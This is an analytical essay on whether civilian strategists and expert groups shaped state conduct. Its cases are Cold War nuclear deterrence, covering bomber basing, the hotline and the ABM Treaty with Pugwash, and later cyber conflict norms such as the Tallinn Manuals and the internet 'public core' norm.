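In the early 1950s the United States planned to send its bombers against the Soviet Union from bases in Europe, North Africa and Asia, within easy reach of Soviet aircraft. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, led a study for the Air Force that compared ways of basing the bombers. He and his colleagues found that a surprise attack could destroy most of them on the ground. They proposed keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refuelling. They briefed officers dozens of times, and the Air Force accepted much of the plan before RAND issued the full secret report in 1954.

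Wohlstetter (1958) later complained, in his famous *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, that Western defence policy had almost gone back to its pre-Sputnik assumptions, chiefly that owning nuclear weapons was enough to deter an attack. He argued that an enemy would count only the weapons that could survive a first strike, receive their orders, reach the Soviet Union and get through its defences. Suppose a country has 1,000 bombers. If a fifth survive the attack, half of those reach enemy territory and half of those get past the defences, the enemy faces 50 bombers. If a better-planned attack leaves only 20 survivors, the enemy faces five at the same rates.

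Wohlstetter published his article partly because private advice had stopped working. In an essay excerpted by the bookseller AbeBooks, his RAND colleague Bernard Brodie later wrote that the article came out of Wohlstetter's frustration with the Air Force. Wohlstetter had spent more than a year leading another large project on the problem. Brodie called the article the first sharp public reminder that American forces were vulnerable.

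Wohlstetter could not control how people used *The Delicate Balance of Terror* once it was in print. An article of the same title in Air & Space Forces Magazine cited him in support of the view that deterrent strength "must be overwhelming — not marginal." That view suited the Air Force, which wanted more bombers. But Wohlstetter's argument was about whether forces could survive an attack, and by his reasoning a small force that an enemy could not find might deter better than a large one parked in the open.

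The timing is another reason not to give the article much credit. In 1957 the Air Force began keeping some bombers ready to take off within minutes, and the Navy had been working on missile submarines since the mid-1950s. The main remedies were therefore under way before the public read Wohlstetter. His secret studies are more likely to have changed policy than the published article.

The essay did shape how other strategists thought. Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* came out a year later, acknowledged that the essay had profoundly influenced him, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a piece on his legacy. That piece also credits Schelling and his colleagues with helping to shape several American decisions, including the one to keep some bombers in the air at all times.

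None of this required Moscow to agree with Wohlstetter, or even to have heard of him. A submarine that the Soviet navy can't find deters Soviet leaders whatever they think of American strategic theory. Wohlstetter made a real contribution to credibility, but he made it as an adviser to one side. He helped the American government see what would make its threat believable, and the government then bought the forces.

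### A rule for sparing cities

William Kaufmann, another RAND analyst, worked on what the United States should do if deterrence failed. He favoured attacking Soviet bombers, missiles and bases first and holding back enough weapons to threaten Soviet cities. Moscow would then have a reason to spare American cities, because the United States could still destroy Soviet ones.

Analysts' ideas rarely become declared policy as quickly as Kaufmann's did, and the process is rarely as well documented. Kaufmann briefed McNamara in February 1961, a few weeks after McNamara took over the Pentagon, and later helped draft his speeches. In May 1962 McNamara presented the idea in secret to NATO ministers in Athens. In June he announced it publicly at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, saying that in a nuclear war the main targets should be the enemy's forces, not its population.

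Unlike Wohlstetter's advice, this was a proposed rule for both sides. It could save American cities only if Soviet commanders followed it too, and they had little reason to. The United States had far more bombers and long-range missiles in 1962, so a war confined to military targets would have disarmed the Soviet Union and left the United States still heavily armed. Soviet leaders denounced the speech as an attempt to make nuclear war seem acceptable, and suspected that a plan to destroy their missiles was a plan to strike first. In the Istanbul experiment that Anbarcı and colleagues ran, people often refused a suggestion that gave them 1 and the other player 10. Soviet leaders were in a similar position, except that the suggestion came from McNamara, who represented the player who stood to get 10.

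McNamara himself soon backed away from the doctrine. Every new Soviet missile was another target, so the Air Force could use the doctrine to ask for more missiles without limit. By the end of 1963 he had told the services not to use it to decide how many weapons they needed. In its place he adopted a standard called "assured destruction", which he set out publicly in 1965. It required that the United States, after absorbing a surprise attack, still be able to kill a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroy about two-thirds of Soviet industry. His analysts chose those levels largely because extra warheads would add little damage beyond them.

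The Pentagon used assured destruction to decide how many weapons to buy, but commanders did not use it to choose targets, and American war plans continued to include a great many military targets. The plans changed much less than McNamara's speeches did. A Soviet official who relied on the speeches would have concluded in 1962 that the United States meant to spare cities and in 1965 that it meant to destroy them.

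### The hotline

Schelling's part in the hotline began with a doubt about how accidents lead to war. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in December 1960, he remarked that it is easy to imagine an accident but much harder to trace how it would start a war. He looked at how novelists had traced the steps, as in Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, where Albanians bomb Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, the Americans and British make gestures at Cairo, and Cairo bombs Washington.

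Schelling argued that wars come from decisions. A stray explosion leads to war only if a leader mistakes it for an attack, or fears that the other side will do so and strike first. The danger is lower when leaders can delay a response without risking their forces, and when they can quickly ask the other government what happened.

Others besides Schelling thought of a direct link. Miller (2024) found that someone had raised the idea, without success, as early as 1958. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, campaigned for one in 1960. In 1961 Schelling led a government study group on accidental war that recommended better communication with Moscow, so by then he was promoting his own idea from within the government.

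Neither government acted until the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when urgent messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The proposal had made no progress in four years, but now, as Miller describes it, it seemed both appealing and feasible. The United States put it to a disarmament committee in Geneva on 12 December 1962, and the Soviet Union announced its acceptance on 5 April 1963, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*. The two governments signed an agreement that June. Johnson was the first president to use the line in an international crisis. *In Case of Emergency* recounts that during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war he told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about American military movements in the region.

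Of all these ideas, the hotline best fits the theory that an outsider can help rivals coordinate. The writings came first, officials adopted the proposal, and the rival explicitly accepted it. But it was also the easiest case. Each government needed the other to install a link for its own to be useful, the link cost almost nothing, and neither side had to give up a weapon or believe a threat. Because several people made the same suggestion, the case that the crisis hastened the hotline is stronger than the case that Schelling did.

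### Why a defence could be dangerous

The ABM Treaty rests on a much less obvious idea, that a defence against missiles makes a country less safe. Murray Gell-Mann, a physicist who advised the Pentagon on the subject, later explained why he and others came to believe this. A defence could never really protect cities, because an attacker had many ways to defeat or avoid it. But planners on the other side would fear that it might blunt their retaliation, so they would build more missiles. In a crisis, the country with the defence would also be more tempted to strike first, because its defence might cope with the missiles the enemy had left.

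A missile defence can be almost useless against an all-out attack but valuable to a country that strikes first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a defence that can stop 100. If its rival launches everything, 900 missiles get through. But if the country with the defence strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles, it can stop the remaining 100. The rival can foresee this and might build another 1,000 missiles. A first strike that destroyed 90% of them all would then leave 200, and 100 of those would get through the defence. Both countries would have spent heavily without becoming safer.

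Jack Ruina, who ran the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency in the early 1960s, pointed out that in earlier wars, shooting down a tenth of the bombers in each raid limited the damage a force could do over a campaign, because 100 bombers fell to 90 and then to 81 (Ruina, 1986, in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*). But if each bomber carries a nuclear weapon, one that gets through can destroy a city.

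Gell-Mann had made the argument to the American government in an earlier report, but he recalled that officials classified it so highly that very few people read it. He had assumed that everyone important would have the necessary clearance. This is a small example of McAdams's point about publicity, since a secret argument cannot change what people expect of each other, even within one government.

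### "Completely crazy"

The best-known attempt to convey the idea to Moscow was made through the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from both sides, held since 1957. At a meeting in India in January 1964, Ruina, Gell-Mann and Carl Kaysen, who had just left his post as deputy to the president's national security adviser, presented a paper on the dangers of defending cities against missiles. As a courtesy, they showed it to the Soviet delegation first.

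Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, headed that delegation. Gell-Mann recalled that the next morning Millionshchikov quoted Niels Bohr's remark that a correct theory in physics must now be crazy, and said that the Americans' paper met this requirement because it was "completely crazy". He said that people in Moscow stopped him in the street to ask for protection from American missiles. The Americans tried not to laugh when he added that the Soviet government would not win a single vote at the next election if it gave up on protecting them.

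That summer Gell-Mann was at a physics conference in Dubna, north of Moscow. Millionshchikov, who was not taking part, came to the cafeteria to find him. Gell-Mann told Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews, that Millionshchikov asked whether he remembered his remarks in India, said "it's not so crazy", and went back to Moscow. Gell-Mann inferred that somebody had got the idea into the Soviet establishment.

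Gell-Mann told this story 33 years later, and in the same series of interviews he dated the Glassboro summit two years too early. Even if he remembered the conversation correctly, Millionshchikov told him only that one senior scientist, or someone that scientist had spoken to, no longer thought the idea absurd.

The American government had also raised the idea with the Soviet government through an official channel before the scientists did. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. On 16 January 1964, shortly before the meeting in India, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told Dobrynin over lunch that both countries could renounce large missile defences.

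Scientists could give detail to people who knew how to use it. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel reports that American scientists argued in 1964 that missile defences would fail against a determined adversary and would stimulate an arms race. He credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government afterwards.

The conversations continued in a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of Pugwash. The National Security Archive, an American institute that publishes declassified documents, holds an agenda that apparently comes from one of the group's meetings. The Soviet side proposed the agenda, which included how to reduce missile defences and keep them "thin". If the agenda is from the group, Soviet participants were by then raising the subject themselves.

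### Glassboro

By the end of 1966 McNamara had to decide whether to build Nike-X, an American missile defence system. His reasons for deciding then, given in the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum to the president, were the faster Soviet deployment of missiles in hardened silos, the start of a missile defence around Moscow, and a Chinese test of a nuclear-armed missile. None of these reasons had to do with scientists' conferences.

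McNamara opposed a large system and brought in experts to help persuade Lyndon Johnson. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists James Killian, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, all former presidential science advisers, among those present. Herbert York, who had directed research at the Pentagon, also attended. He later recalled that the scientists all said no when McNamara asked them whether to build a defence against a Soviet attack.

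The Soviet leadership still disagreed. On 25 June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara explained over lunch why missile defences were destabilising. Kosygin was "bemused", according to a caption published by the National Security Archive (2021).

Kosygin had heard the argument before. According to a record from the National Security Archive, he told British ministers early that year that he fully understood the view that defences prompted the other side to build new offensive weapons, and he agreed that they were expensive. But he said that if every country could perfect its defences, nuclear war would lose its point and people could live in peace. He was astonished that Britain took the American side, and asked what kind of philosophy "concerned itself with killing people in the cheapest possible way". He also said that the Soviet Union had not made a final decision.

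At Glassboro, Kosygin returned to the theme and criticised a recent speech by McNamara. Johnson told him he had misunderstood McNamara and that the United States wanted to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records Kosygin's reply that he was still shocked that McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones.

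Three years after the talks in India, the Soviet premier could summarise the strategists' argument fairly but rejected it on moral grounds, which shows that a rival can learn an idea from a text or a conversation without accepting it.

In another document from the National Security Archive, a Soviet contact later gave an American official a different explanation of what had gone wrong. He thought McNamara should not have been asked to make his case in front of so many people, because the audience had inhibited him. McNamara had been much more convincing when the two of them talked alone. The contact also said that the Soviet government had been debating missile defence at length, and that a diplomat couldn't dispute the technical arguments made by opponents of an agreement. The American official took these opponents to be the Soviet military. If the contact's account was accurate, physicists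 like Millionshchikov and Artsimovich could offer technical expertise that diplomats lacked.

### From refusal to treaty

American policy then moved away from the idea as well. In September 1967 McNamara gave a speech explaining why a large missile defence would feed the arms race, then ended it by announcing a smaller one, aimed at China. He was the most powerful official who believed the strategists' argument, but he could not get his own government to act on it fully. Johnson faced pressure from Congress and the military, and an election was a year away.

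On 1 July 1968 Washington and Moscow announced that they would negotiate. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969, when Richard Nixon was president. In 1970 American negotiators offered a choice between banning missile defences and allowing them only around each capital. The Soviet side quickly accepted the second option, but Washington withdrew the offer because Congress did not want to pay to defend the American capital. Whatever had changed Soviet minds, Moscow was by then more willing than Washington to accept a very low limit on missile defences.

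The May 1972 treaty let each country defend its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. Both governments promised not to defend their whole territory, and wrote in the preamble that limits on missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. Ruina, Gell-Mann and Kaysen had said much the same in India. The large radars that a nationwide defence would need take years to build and show up in satellite photographs, so each side could check that the other was complying.

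The scientists' idea got its force from governments, and it lost that force after 30 years, when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Pugwash (2026) counts this as the first in a series of losses that continued with the end of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the expiry of New START in February 2026.

### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

Two political scientists have made the strongest case that they did. Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that American arms control experts worked out the theory and won over their own government before the idea spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista put more weight on the links between scientists in the two countries and traced how unofficial groups influenced Soviet policy on several weapons. In a review of the book, Abrams (2001) called the argument powerful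 and noted that Evangelista compares it carefully with other explanations.

Some of the evidence comes from the Soviet participants. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, cites a draft report that Millionshchikov wrote for the Academy of Sciences in September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, which lists the treaty among the agreements that had resulted from Pugwash proposals. But Millionshchikov had led the Soviet side of Pugwash and was reporting on its achievements. He also credited it with the Limited Test-Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and two other agreements, so his report does little to show what Pugwash contributed to any one of them.

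A later letter has a similar weakness. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms-Control Advisers* describes how a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to their American colleagues in the 1980s, recalling that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists that missile defences were futile and counterproductive. The committee wanted to know whether the Americans had since changed their minds, so it had a reason to bring up the earlier lesson, though that doesn't make its account untrue.

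Evangelista himself lists other explanations for the Soviet change of course: the economic burden of the arms race, fear of nuclear war, and the rough parity in missiles that the Soviet Union had reached by the end of the 1960s. A government that has caught up has less to lose by freezing the competition. The defence around Moscow was also expensive and not very effective, and American missiles with several warheads each were about to make it less effective. Bargaining may be a stronger explanation, because Soviet leaders had reason to fear that the United States, with its more advanced technology, would win a race in defences. A treaty that stopped both sides would therefore suit them even if they thought missile defence was harmless.

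Americans protested against interceptors near their cities, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the programme. Officials who defended the treaty in 1972 argued that Congress would have limited the American system anyway, and that the United States could not match Soviet production of offensive missiles until 1978. Nixon also wanted an agreement before the 1972 election.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) offers a way to combine these explanations by arguing that the treaty succeeded because people who wanted fewer weapons, people who wanted stability and people who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union could all support it. This fits the theory of focal points well, since two governments that settle on the same rule must agree on what each will do but can have different reasons for doing it. It also makes the treaty poor evidence that either government believed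 the theory. Several scholars have since argued that many American policymakers never accepted mutual vulnerability and kept seeking an advantage after 1972.

Rani Martin, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), tested each step of Evangelista's account and was undecided on the most important one. She thought it about equally likely that the scientists' warnings swayed Soviet leaders and that the leaders would have agreed to limits anyway. She argued that if the scientists had an effect, it was because leaders already had other strong reasons to agree. A reader writing a doctorate on arms control warned her that a case chosen because it succeeded is weak evidence of how often such talks work. Martin replied that the talks were probably needed for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits, but were not strictly necessary for a treaty.

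More documents might settle the question, but there may not be many. In 1994 Evangelista said he had found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Kubbig (1998) used previously neglected sources on Pugwash and concluded that the conferences mattered as a place to communicate but had clear limits.

The scientists probably helped convince Soviet officials that the American proposal wasn't a trick, and gave supporters of a treaty technical arguments to use against their own military. That would matter most if the Soviet government was divided, as the Soviet contact said it was. But cost and fear of American technology can explain most of the outcome without the scientists. The treaty also isn't evidence that outsiders can make threats credible, because it worked by leaving both sides' existing threats in place.

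### The historians' case against the strategists

The historian Bruce Kuklick doubts that civilian thinkers had much effect on deterrence between the superpowers. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), he follows them from George Kennan to Henry Kissinger and argues that the most influential were those, like Kissinger, who understood politics and the exercise of power. Other brilliant thinkers often provided "at best, a rationale for policies adopted for political reasons." Heineman, reviewing the book, thought it destroyed many long-standing beliefs about the importance of academic thought in policymaking.

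The sceptics' case is strongest on the Ann Arbor speech, which looks like the strategists' greatest success. Marc Trachtenberg and Francis Gavin, historians who have worked through the period's government records, stress the politics of the Western alliance. Washington did not want France, or worse, West Germany, to have its own nuclear weapons. A strategy of carefully chosen targets needed a single commander, which was a good argument against independent European forces, and McNamara said in the speech that such forces were dangerous, expensive and lacking in credibility. On this reading, Kaufmann supplied a respectable reason for something the government wanted anyway. Gavin goes further and argues that "flexible response", the strategy historians usually credit to the Kennedy administration, changed American plans for Europe much less than the speeches suggested.

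McNamara gave the sceptics more support in 1983, when he wrote that he had privately advised Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that he believed they had agreed. Throughout those years, NATO's declared policy was to use them first if it was losing a conventional war. If McNamara remembered correctly, the presidents' intentions were nearly the opposite of the doctrine the strategists debated.

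Much the same happened with missile defence. The historian James Cameron notes that the 1972 agreements fitted Schelling's vision of arms control well, but that by 1985 Schelling was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks". In *The Double Game*, Cameron argues that Nixon did not share that vision even in 1972. He preferred nuclear superiority and accepted limits because Congress would no longer pay for it.

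Strategists' ideas could also influence senior officials without having the intended effect on the enemy. John McNaughton, a friend of Schelling's who became one of McNamara's closest aides, helped plan the bombing of North Vietnam in 1965. The planners hoped that gradually increasing the attacks would send a message, much as Schelling's work suggested that limited force could. Hanoi kept fighting, either because it did not receive the message or because it did not care.

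The sceptics are persuasive about who made the decisions, but less so against the claim that a text can create a focal point, because a rationale may be just what two governments need. Kosygin and Nixon each had their own reasons to stop building missile defences, but they still needed a particular limit and an explanation that their generals and allies could accept, and the strategists had both ready. The sceptics' criticism is also fairly weak against Wohlstetter's secret basing study, since the Air Force changed its plans after hearing it. It is stronger against Kaufmann's doctrine, which failed with the Soviet government and which McNamara himself soon stopped relying on.

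### Outsiders with security clearances

Most of these strategists were outsiders only in a narrow sense, because many worked under government contract and knew government secrets. *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (Brodie, 1965) states on its cover page that the Air Force sponsored the research and that Brodie's views were not official. Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known writer on nuclear war, advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civil defence agency and the Gaither Committee, which reviewed American defences for Eisenhower in 1957. *The Myth of Overkill*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, includes a note that its author had attended Pugwash conferences in Moscow and London and was a consultant to the American arms control agency.

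The distinction between adviser and official was just as weak at the universities. Around 1960, a seminar on arms control run by Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology included Schelling, Kissinger, Wiesner and McGeorge Bundy. In January 1961, Bundy became Kennedy's national security adviser and Wiesner his science adviser, and they took the seminar's ideas with them into the White House. By contrast, the former officials who issued public appeals about nuclear weapons in 1982 and 2007 were trying to influence policy after leaving office.

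The Soviet participants were even closer to their government, which decided who could travel. Gell-Mann thought most of the delegation in India were afraid to speak, and that Millionshchikov could talk freely because the Party trusted him. In his report, Millionshchikov described Pugwash as a dialogue between experts who could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible for arms control.

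These connections made the talks more useful, since each side could assume that the other's officials would hear what it said. They also made the Americans easier to dismiss. Millionshchikov called the paper presented in India crazy and described its reasoning as "exchange ratio arguments from the Rand Corporation", though RAND had not written it.

Evangelista has asked whether the same method could work between the United States and China. Soviet and American scientists rarely met, so the few who did were valuable to their governments. Americans and Chinese meet far more often, so each contact counts for less. He also wonders whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that Soviet physicists had, and whether those leaders could follow scientific advice that the rest of the security establishment opposed.

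## Do governments follow rules of conduct that experts wrote without a mandate?

Cyber conflict is probably the closest modern parallel to the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. States carry out cyberattacks in secret, usually deny them, and often aim to damage a rival's equipment. Experts with no authority over any government have written rules for cyber conflict, and many governments have since published their own views on the same questions.

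Rules of conduct that experts wrote without a mandate could give governments a shared vocabulary, narrow their disagreements, or change their behavior. Each effect needs separate evidence, because a government can adopt the experts' terms without changing what it does.

### How experts wrote the Tallinn Manuals

In 2007 attackers disrupted the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries, and in 2008 others attacked Georgian sites during the war with Russia. States had written the law on the use of force with armies in mind, and it was unclear how it applied to such attacks. In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, asked a group of experts to work this out. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the United States Naval War College, directed them. Their Tallinn Manual came out in 2013 and covered the most serious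 cyber operations, those that amount to a use of force or happen during a war.

Most cyber operations never reach that level, so a new group of about twenty experts spent three years on a second edition that also covers peacetime subjects such as sovereignty and human rights. Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017) has 154 rules, each with a long commentary. The experts wrote it mainly for lawyers who advise governments.

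Schmitt explained on Just Security in 2017 that the experts meant each rule to state the law as it stood, not as it should be, and adopted a rule only if all of them agreed. Requiring unanimity kept the rules broad. One rule gives a state authority over the cyber infrastructure, people and activities on its territory, which hardly any government would dispute. According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page, the book represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or any state.

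Like the RAND strategists, these experts were outsiders only in a narrow sense. Governments fund the centre, and Schmitt taught at an American military college. The Dutch foreign ministry arranged for officials from dozens of states to comment on drafts of the second edition, though the experts decided the wording. These connections gave the manual an audience in Western ministries, but they also gave Russian officials reason to see it as a NATO project.

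Expert manuals on other kinds of warfare had already influenced governments. Dahl, who helped to write several, notes that they multiplied as states made fewer treaties. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Status and Influence of Expert Manuals*, Britain and Canada relied heavily on the San Remo Manual, an expert text on naval warfare, when they wrote their own military manuals, and Denmark's military manual repeatedly cites Tallinn Manual 2.0. Armed forces use their military manuals to instruct officers, so a citation in one means more than a citation in a speech.

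### Eleven cyber operations

Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, studied eleven cyber operations from after the first manual's publication to see whether the states involved had accepted its rules. They found it unclear whether states were ready to do so. States differed in how much they wanted legal certainty, and many preferred to stay silent or ambiguous about which rules applied.

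The United States left its legal position ambiguous after the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. It blamed North Korea, and Barack Obama promised a proportional response at a time and place of his choosing. But he called the attack "cybervandalism", a word with no meaning in international law, so he did not commit himself to a view about which rule North Korea had broken or what the United States could do in return.

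A victim state's silence is hard to interpret. The state might accept a rule but not want to reveal how it identified the attacker. It might reject the rule, or it might be doing the same thing to another state. Efrony and Shany's evidence therefore shows only that states had not publicly embraced the rules by 2018, not that they had rejected them.

Boer, in *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, questioned how the study framed the problem. Anyone who writes a legal manual must claim to restate existing law, and she argued that this claim affects what it means to ask whether states use the manual. If the experts described the law correctly, a government could obey every rule without reading the manual. Mačák, in *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, was more hopeful. He thought that states had regulated cyber conflict so little because of a strategic dilemma peculiar to it, and that private initiatives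 had a critical part to play in developing the law.

Efrony and Shany themselves thought the manual's rules might become more attractive to governments, which increasingly needed to respond to cyberattacks together. Allies who want to punish an attacker jointly have to agree on what it did wrong.

### Governments publish their own views

Governments now say more about the law in general than they used to. A few published their views as early as 2012, and many more have done so since about 2018. Agnes Kasper, who heads the law branch at CCDCOE, told a Council of Europe committee in September 2025 that 35 states and two international organisations, the African Union and the European Union, had issued statements. Counting the members of both unions, the statements cover more than 100 countries.

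No one appears to have published a count of how many of these statements cite, accept or reject the manual's rules, but some governments have openly accepted or rejected them. In a 2019 letter to parliament, the Dutch government generally endorsed the manual's rule on violations of sovereignty. In a paper published the same year, the French defence ministry rejected the experts' definition of an attack as too narrow, because a cyber operation can disable a system without physically damaging it.

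The best available comparison covers only NATO. In 2026 Kasper and Karine Veersalu, a former researcher at the centre, found that 17 of the 32 allies had published their own positions and that ten more were covered only by an EU declaration of November 2024. The table compares the manual's rules with the allies' views, as summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*.

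| Subject | Rule in Tallinn Manual 2.0 | Allies' published views |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | States must not violate another state's sovereignty by cyber means | Most agree. Britain, with some American support, calls sovereignty a guiding principle that a state cannot breach |
| Intervention | States may not intervene in each other's affairs by cyber means | They agree, often giving tampering with elections as an example |
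| Due diligence | States must not let others use their territory for seriously harmful operations | Most call this binding. Britain and the United States say it is not yet |
| Use of force | An operation counts as force if its scale and effects match those of conventional force | All judge by effects, and many would count severe economic harm |
| Attack in wartime | An operation that can be expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction | They broadly agree, but have not settled whether data can be a target |

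The allies' views are close to the manual on most of these subjects, but that doesn't prove the manual persuaded them. The experts started from the UN Charter and earlier court rulings, which government lawyers also read. Kasper and Veersalu also have close ties to the manual's sponsor, and analysts who know the manual's terms well may use them to summarise governments' views.

Britain's disagreement with the Tallinn Manual is better evidence of the manual's influence. In May 2018, 15 months after the second edition appeared, the British attorney general said he was not persuaded that sovereignty gave rise to a specific rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. Governments have argued about that point ever since. In *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, Ingber uses "catalysts" to mean events that force a government to decide how it reads a rule, and she credits the Tallinn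 manuals with driving states to consider the rules on cyber conflict. Once a well-known book attributes a rule to a government, that government has to respond, even if it might otherwise have kept quiet.

Officials from 46 states discussed national positions at meetings in 2024. Kasper reports that they often worried that if they published nothing, non-state actors would fill the gap or richer countries would settle the law without them. The experts may therefore have influenced some governments by giving them a reason to publish their own positions first.

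The experts now also follow the governments. When CCDCOE began a third edition of the Tallinn Manual, it invited specialists around the world to suggest how the rules should change in light of what states had done. In a University of Reading announcement, Schmitt said that states were "taking stands" on how the law governs cyber activities. Specialists were still contributing in June 2025, when the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced that two of its lawyers had worked on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Just Security's profile of Marko Milanovic, one of the editors, describes the third edition as ongoing. The centre has also helped to produce a handbook that shows governments how to write their own positions.

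### Agreement among allies and among rivals

A deterrence regime has to work between rivals, and NATO's members are not rivals. Russia and China have accepted a series of United Nations reports, adopted by consensus, under which international law applies in cyberspace, but states still disagree about how it applies. The last of these reports came out in July 2025 and added little that was new, according to WiredGov's *UN Norms*. A permanent UN forum took over in March 2026.

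None of the allies' positions calls for a new treaty. By contrast, Russia still questioned in 2024 whether existing law was enough, according to *International Law and Cyberspace*, a lecture by Visek (2024), then acting legal adviser at the US State Department. China accepts the principles of the UN Charter "in theory", according to EU Cyber Direct.

Rivals can also use the same word to mean different things. Most Western governments invoke sovereignty to object when a foreign state damages their computers. Russia and China also use it to justify strict national control over the internet, according to *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025). The manual may have helped make sovereignty the central term of the debate, but two governments that promise to respect it could still expect quite different conduct from each other.

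One contributor to a 2021 United Nations compendium of national statements argued that states could become more predictable if they knew each other's positions, even where those positions differ. This is a benefit, but it does not amount to a focal point.

### A phrase that reached the UN

One proposal is easier to trace. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials, engineers and academics, began work at the 2017 Munich Security Conference. Late that year it called on everyone to protect the "public core" of the internet, a phrase from a 2015 report that Dennis Broeders wrote for a Dutch government advisory council. The core includes the parts the whole network depends on, such as undersea cables and the systems that route traffic and translate names into addresses.

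*Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), the final report of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, proposed eight norms. One is that neither states nor anyone else should intentionally and substantially damage the "general availability or integrity" of the internet's public core, or knowingly allow others to do so.

The idea then moved into official texts:

- In November 2018 France launched the Paris Call, a declaration that many governments and companies signed. It drew on five of the eight norms and made special reference to the public core, according to a 2019 briefing, ICANN GAC's *Meeting with Global Commission on Stability of Cyberspace*.
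- In 2019 the European Union's Cybersecurity Act gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the task of helping governments develop policies to protect the public core.
- In 2021 two UN groups endorsed what the commission called "fundamental components" of the norm in its *Statement on the Interpretation of the Norm on Non-Interference*. The Russian and American experts both belonged to the smaller group.

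The distinctive wording makes this much better evidence of influence than the similarity between the Tallinn rules and national positions. But the official texts do less than the list may suggest. The EU law assigns a task to an agency but doesn't prohibit states from attacking anything, and compliance with the UN reports is voluntary. The claim that the UN endorsed the commission's idea also comes mainly from the commission itself, which had an interest in making it.

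The norm was also easy to accept. Nearly every government depends on the internet, so few would want to break it for everyone. The commission also deliberately allowed states that support the norm to engage in activities "more limited in purpose and scope", so a government could endorse the norm and continue to spy on ministries or sabotage a particular factory.

Even so, the public core norm had many competitors. Digital Watch's *Global commission on stability of the cyberspace, towards a cyber stability framework* records that various organisations had proposed about 150 draft norms by 2019. The public core probably did better than most because it had a memorable name, official backers such as the Dutch government, and a purpose that almost everybody shared. Governments ignored far more proposals than they took up, and the ignored ones are just as relevant to how often outsiders succeed.

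The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace could not control how governments used its phrase. In September 2021 Russia submitted a paper to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, that referred to the core's "integrity and security", its "stability and integrity" and its "integrity, resilience, and stability". In a 2022 statement, the commission objected that the norm and the UN reports covered only availability and integrity. It argued that a duty to keep the core "secure" could become an argument for putting governments in charge of it, and it defended the present system, in which companies and technical bodies help to run the internet. Schelling had described how a party can weaken a focal point by multiplying definitions, but Russia may simply have been pursuing its long-standing aim of more state control.

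### What governments went on doing

The evidence that any of these texts changed conduct is weak. Even norms that governments negotiated themselves have failed. In July 2015 experts from 20 states, including Russia, agreed that no state should knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and the British and American governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia denies carrying out such attacks. Because it was already fighting in eastern Ukraine, it might also have argued that a peacetime norm did not apply.

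The United States has also relied on more than legal argument. Mačák cites a *New York Times* report that US Cyber Command had targeted individual Russian hackers in 2018 to deter them from interfering in the midterm elections. This threat came directly from the organisation that could carry it out, and it did not depend on the hackers knowing any manual's position on sovereignty.

Legal advice may still have prevented some operations. If a government lawyer consulted the manual and advised against an attack, outsiders would probably never hear of it. It is therefore impossible to conclude that the rules have had no effect on conduct, but their supporters also have little evidence of one. The record does show that governments have adopted some of the experts' terms and now argue about narrower questions, such as whether sovereignty is a rule.

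### Why a legal rule is not a threat

A legal rule sets out what states may and may not do, while a deterrent threat sets out what one state will do to another. The law often lets a victim respond but hardly ever requires it to, so an attacker that knows it is breaking a rule may still expect nothing to happen.

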